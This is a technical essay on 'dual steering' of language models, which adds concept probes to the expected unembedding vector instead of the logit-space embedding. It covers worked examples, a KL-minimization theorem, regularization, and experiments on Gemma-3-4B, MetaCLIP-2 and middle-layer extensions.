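Averaging the λs of two contexts gives a different midpoint from averaging their φs. Suppose a model chooses among pictures of a black dog, a black-and-white dog and a white dog. For the caption "a black dog" the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and for "a white dog" they are reversed. Averaging the λs multiplies the two predictions together, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the probability of the black-and-white dog from 0.09 to 0.32. Averaging the φs mixes the predictions and leaves it at 0.09. In MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images,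 Park and colleagues found that the black-and-white dog was much more probable halfway between the λs for these two captions than at either end.

### Adding the probe to φ

Ordinary steering with a probe β adds a multiple of β to λ. Park and colleagues call this Euclidean steering. Dual steering adds β to the expected unembedding vector instead:

φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

This removes the type mismatch, because φ is an average of unembedding vectors and β also belongs on that side. To carry it out, we need the corresponding change in λ. A small step Δλ changes the probability of token y by about

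P(y | λ) (γ(y) − φ(λ))ᵀΔλ.

Multiplying by γ(y) and adding up over all tokens gives the change in φ, which is Cov[γ | λ]Δλ. Each step of dual steering therefore solves

Cov[γ | λ]Δλ = εβ

for a small number ε.

The steering direction from the 2023 paper is a special case of dual steering, the first step from a uniform prediction. At λ = 0 every logit is zero, so all tokens are equally probable and Cov[γ | λ] equals Cov(γ). The solution is then εCov(γ)⁻¹β, which is the 2023 paper's steering direction if β is a word-pair direction. A model's real predictions are usually far from uniform.

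Unlike Euclidean steering, exact dual steering also gives the same probabilities in equivalent models, whose vectors differ only by an invertible linear map.

### "Father", "mother" and "friend"

Suppose a model predicts "father" with probability 0.8 and "mother" and "friend" with probability 0.1 each. The unembedding vectors of these three tokens are, in order, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1.5, 1). The probe β = (1, 0) is the vector from "father" to "mother", so βᵀλ equals the log-odds of "mother" over "father". But "friend" has a larger dot product with β than "mother" does.

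The covariance over the vocabulary and the covariance under the current prediction are

[[0.39, 0.22], [0.22, 0.22]] and [[0.26, 0.13], [0.13, 0.09]].

Multiplying β by the inverse of each gives two alternatives to β itself:

| Matrix inverted | Vector added to λ | First-order change, "mother" | First-order change, "friend" | "Friend" once "mother" equals "father" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0.075 | 0.125 | 59% |
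| Vocabulary covariance | (6, −6) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 15% |
| Current covariance | (11.25, −15.6) | 1 | 0 | 10% |

The first-order changes are rates per unit of the added vector. Because the vectors have different lengths, only the ratios within each row can be compared between rows. To first order, adding β raises "friend" more than "mother". Adding the vector computed with the vocabulary covariance raises "mother" more than "friend", and adding the one computed with the current covariance doesn't change "friend".

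The last column compares the methods after steering each until "mother" is as probable as "father". For the current covariance, we recompute the direction as we steer. If we kept the first direction throughout, the probability of "friend" would fall to 7%.

Dual steering works perfectly here because, with three tokens in two dimensions, the only way to move φ along β is to move probability from "father" to "mother". A real vocabulary has many more tokens than dimensions, so other changes in the probabilities can have the same effect on φ, and the guarantee has to come from a theorem.

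### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues assume that the probe gives the concept's probability exactly, P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(βᵀλ + b) for every λ. Steering means reaching a chosen probe score, βᵀλ = c. Among all context embeddings with that score, let λ̂ be one that minimizes KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ). The first part of the theorem says that if λ̂ exists, then

φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some t.

This follows because the gradient of the divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), and the gradient must be a multiple of β at any point that minimizes the divergence among points with the same probe score.

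For any probe β, even a bad one, dual steering gives the smallest change in the whole prediction for a given change in the probe's score. But some of that change is intended, and the goal is to minimize only the unintended part.

The second part therefore needs another assumption. Merge each pair of words that differ only in the concept, so "father" and "mother" become "parent" while "friend" stays as it is. The probabilities of the merged items form the off-target distribution, which is 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. A prediction is concept-factorizable if every pair divides its probability between its two words in the same proportion. The divergence then splits into two terms:

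KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m₀ · KL(concept) + KL(off-target),

where m₀ is the pairs' total probability before steering. The first term is the same for every λ with the chosen probe score, so minimizing the total also minimizes the off-target change.

Factorization is a strong requirement. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a prediction factorizes exactly when the log-odds are the same for every pair. The theorem requires factorization at the starting point and at every λ with the target score. Together these points span the whole space, so the vector "mother" minus "father" must equal "aunt" minus "uncle". In real models such differences only roughly align, so the second guarantee is approximate.

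The theorem also helps explain why Euclidean steering leaks probability to words like "friend". Adding a vector to λ solves a similar problem with the divergence reversed, KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀). The weight on the concept term is then the pairs' total probability *after* steering, so moving probability away from the pairs can make that term smaller.

### Why the algorithm needs regularization

An expected unembedding vector is a probability-weighted average, so it always lies in the convex hull of the tokens' vectors. In the example, φ starts at (0.25, 0.1) and can move 0.8 to the right before the probability of "father" reaches zero. No prediction has a φ beyond that point. Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps of λ instead of jumping to a target φ.

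The second obstacle is that Cov[γ | λ] has no inverse when a prediction concentrates on a few tokens. If those tokens are "father" and "uncle", no small step in λ can move φ along the gender direction.

The algorithm handles this by adding αI to the covariance. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute Cov[γ | λ] from the current probabilities.
2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β.
3. Move λ a fixed distance along v.

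In the experiments this continued until the target concept had a probability of 0.9999.

When nearly all the probability is on one token, the covariance is much smaller than αI, so v points almost along β and dual steering begins as Euclidean steering. According to Park and colleagues, such steps spread the probability over more tokens, which restores some variation in the concept. In their experiments, the cosine between β and the actual movement of φ rose over the first few steps, then fell as the path approached the edge of the region again.

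Adding αI also means that equivalent models no longer agree exactly, because it reintroduces ordinary Euclidean length. Park and colleagues tuned α and used 0.005 for both models.

Computing and inverting the full covariance at each step would take around a trillion multiplications for Gemma-3-4B, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Park and colleagues keep only the 20,000 most probable tokens and solve the equation with 20 rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which never builds the matrix. This reduces the work roughly a thousandfold, but a fixed steering vector needs no such calculation.

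### Experiments on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

For Gemma, Park and colleagues took contexts from C4, a large collection of web text. The concepts were English⇒French and three changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains". They kept only contexts in which the three most probable tokens all belonged to the relevant word lists and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. For MetaCLIP-2, they used captions as contexts and a fixed set of images as the vocabulary. The concepts included yellow⇒green for generated pictures of shapes and carrot⇒broccoli for photographs.

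They built two probes for each concept. One was the usual difference in means of λ, and the other was the difference in means of φ. They added each of them both to λ and to φ, then compared the methods at equal probabilities of the target concept, using three measures of off-target change:

- the total probability of the word pairs, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering;
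- the change in the ranking of the off-target items, weighted by their original probabilities.

Dual steering generally did better on all three. In one context, "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", Euclidean steering toward the third person moved much of the probability onto the word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering of the caption "a photo of one cat" toward dogs passed through a stage where the top image showed a cat and a dog together.

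The comparison is fair because the methods are matched by concept probability, so neither can look better just by steering less. But the comparison leaves out the most informative alternative, the fixed direction Cov(γ)⁻¹β, which already removed most of the leakage in the three-word example. Without it, the experiments don't show how much recomputing the covariance improves on the 2023 method. They also cover only single predictions, so we don't know how dual steering affects longer generated text.

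### When adding the difference in means works

Euclidean steering sometimes preserved the off-target distribution well, most often with the plain difference in means of λ. Park and colleagues explain that this happens when the total probability of the word pairs stays roughly constant along the path. The concept term in the reversed divergence is then constant too, so Euclidean steering also minimizes the off-target term. Even then, the ranking of the off-target items could shift, and Park and colleagues still prefer dual steering.

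A simpler reason may be that the difference in means of λ is a displacement rather than a probe, so it can be added to λ without a type mismatch. In the three-word example, suppose a second context swaps the probabilities of "father" and "mother" and leaves "friend" at 10%. The difference between the two context embeddings is 4.16 times (1, −1). Adding it to the first λ gives exactly the second prediction, and "friend" rises only to 15% halfway before returning to 10%. In this example, the difference happens to have the same direction as Cov(γ)⁻¹β.

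Using that difference as a probe in dual steering now creates a mismatch. The difference still separated the two groups of contexts well, as did the difference in means of φ.

### Dependence on the probe

The theorem requires every context embedding with the same probe score to have the same concept probability, which good separation doesn't guarantee. Park and colleagues found that this condition fails. At a given score, the embeddings produced by dual steering typically had a lower concept probability than those of real test contexts.

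One would expect this from a method that raises a probe's score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the current prediction. If an imperfect probe responds to a direction that hardly affects that prediction, moving along it raises the score with almost no increase in KL divergence. The inverse covariance gives such directions large weights, limited only by the αI term. Although dual steering can't turn a poor probe into a good steering direction, it still did better than Euclidean steering with the same imperfect probes.

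### Log-odds and probabilities

The 2026 paper also objects to judging steering by logit differences, the measure used in the "king" and "queen" experiment. A vector can raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king", leave those of "King" over "king" unchanged, and still move most of the probability to an unrelated word. In the three-word example, all three methods raise the log-odds of "mother" over "father" by 2.08, but the probability of "friend" ends at 59%, 15% or 10%, depending on the method.

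The same increase in log-odds can also change probability by very different amounts. An increase of 1 raises a word's probability from 50% to 73%, or from 0.1% to 0.27%.

The ideal result can even depend on whether we measure log-odds or probabilities. Suppose we raise the probability of "mother" to equal that of "father" while keeping the log-odds of "friend" over "father" fixed. The probability of "friend" then falls from 10% to 6%. Keeping it at 10% would require raising its logit relative to that of "father". Log-odds are still useful for checking whether a direction distinguishes two words, but they don't show what the model is likely to write.

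### Extensions to middle layers

Dual steering applies only at the softmax layer, while most steering takes place earlier. *FishBack* is the most direct extension. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of λ with respect to an activation at an earlier layer. A small change d in that activation changes λ by about Jd, so its effect on the prediction depends on JᵀCov[γ | λ]J. Wang and colleagues steer with

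(JᵀCov[γ | λ]J + αI)⁻¹Jᵀβ.

This matrix comes from the model's derivatives at the current input, unlike the activation covariances used in other middle-layer methods. If J is invertible and α is zero, the formula reduces to J⁻¹Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹β, the change in the activation that produces the dual step at the last layer.

The experiments covered three verb forms in three models and used Park and colleagues' rule for choosing contexts. The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's at equal concept probability, so values above 1 favor FishBack. It covers four layers of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the other two models.

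| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Jᵀβ without the covariance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The second row isolates the covariance best, because everything else stays the same. CAA did better than FishBack in about 30% of cases. FishBack's advantage over Jᵀβ was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, roughly three quarters of the way through.

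Wang and colleagues attribute this to a more even matrix at those layers, which leaves less to correct. Their implementation may also contribute, because it adjusts the formula's direction to have a fixed cosine with Jᵀβ (0.5 in the larger models). Without this adjustment, the median cosine was 0.68 to 0.76 at the early and middle layers and 0.82 to 0.87 at the deepest ones. The adjustment therefore exaggerates the correction, most of all at the deepest layers, where the advantage disappeared.

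Using Cov[γ | λ] at an earlier layer without J worked badly. Its off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's in GPT-2 and 1.41 to 3.56 times in Qwen. Llama had too few usable cases to tell. In the two larger models, the matrix barely changed the direction of Jᵀβ at the early and middle layers.

Steering at an earlier layer takes much more compute than steering at the last layer. For one prediction in an 8-billion-parameter model, it takes the equivalent of about 340 partial runs of the model. The ideal step has the same first-order effect on the next token at every layer, so the extra compute would be justified only by a better effect on later text. The experiments measured only the effect on the next token.

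Other work confirms that few directions matter to the output at these layers. Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of 18 out of 768 at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small and 131 at layer 11. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the matrix. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) also reports a rank that grows with depth but stays far below the number of dimensions. *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) reports an effective rank of 8 for the softmax covariance at intermediate layers of standard transformers with 516 dimensions. Any inverse computed at these layers therefore depends heavily on regularization.

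*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares this kind of output-based geometry with one estimated from where activations naturally occur. The two resembled each other much more than either resembled Euclidean geometry. This suggests that staying near typical activations could prevent some harmful steering without computing J.

None of these studies repeats the Gemma and MetaCLIP-2 experiments. The closest work at the last layer is *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which optimizes a separate steering vector for each position in a response to increase a reward. It penalizes each vector u by ½uᵀFu, where F is the average of Cov[γ | λ] over the model's unsteered responses. Changing one token also changes the context of every later token, but the paper proves that for small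 vectors and a fixed response length, the gradient of this penalty matches the gradient of the KL divergence between whole responses to first order. The method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. It uses no concept probe, so the work supports using the covariance to measure side effects but is not evidence for dual steering itself.
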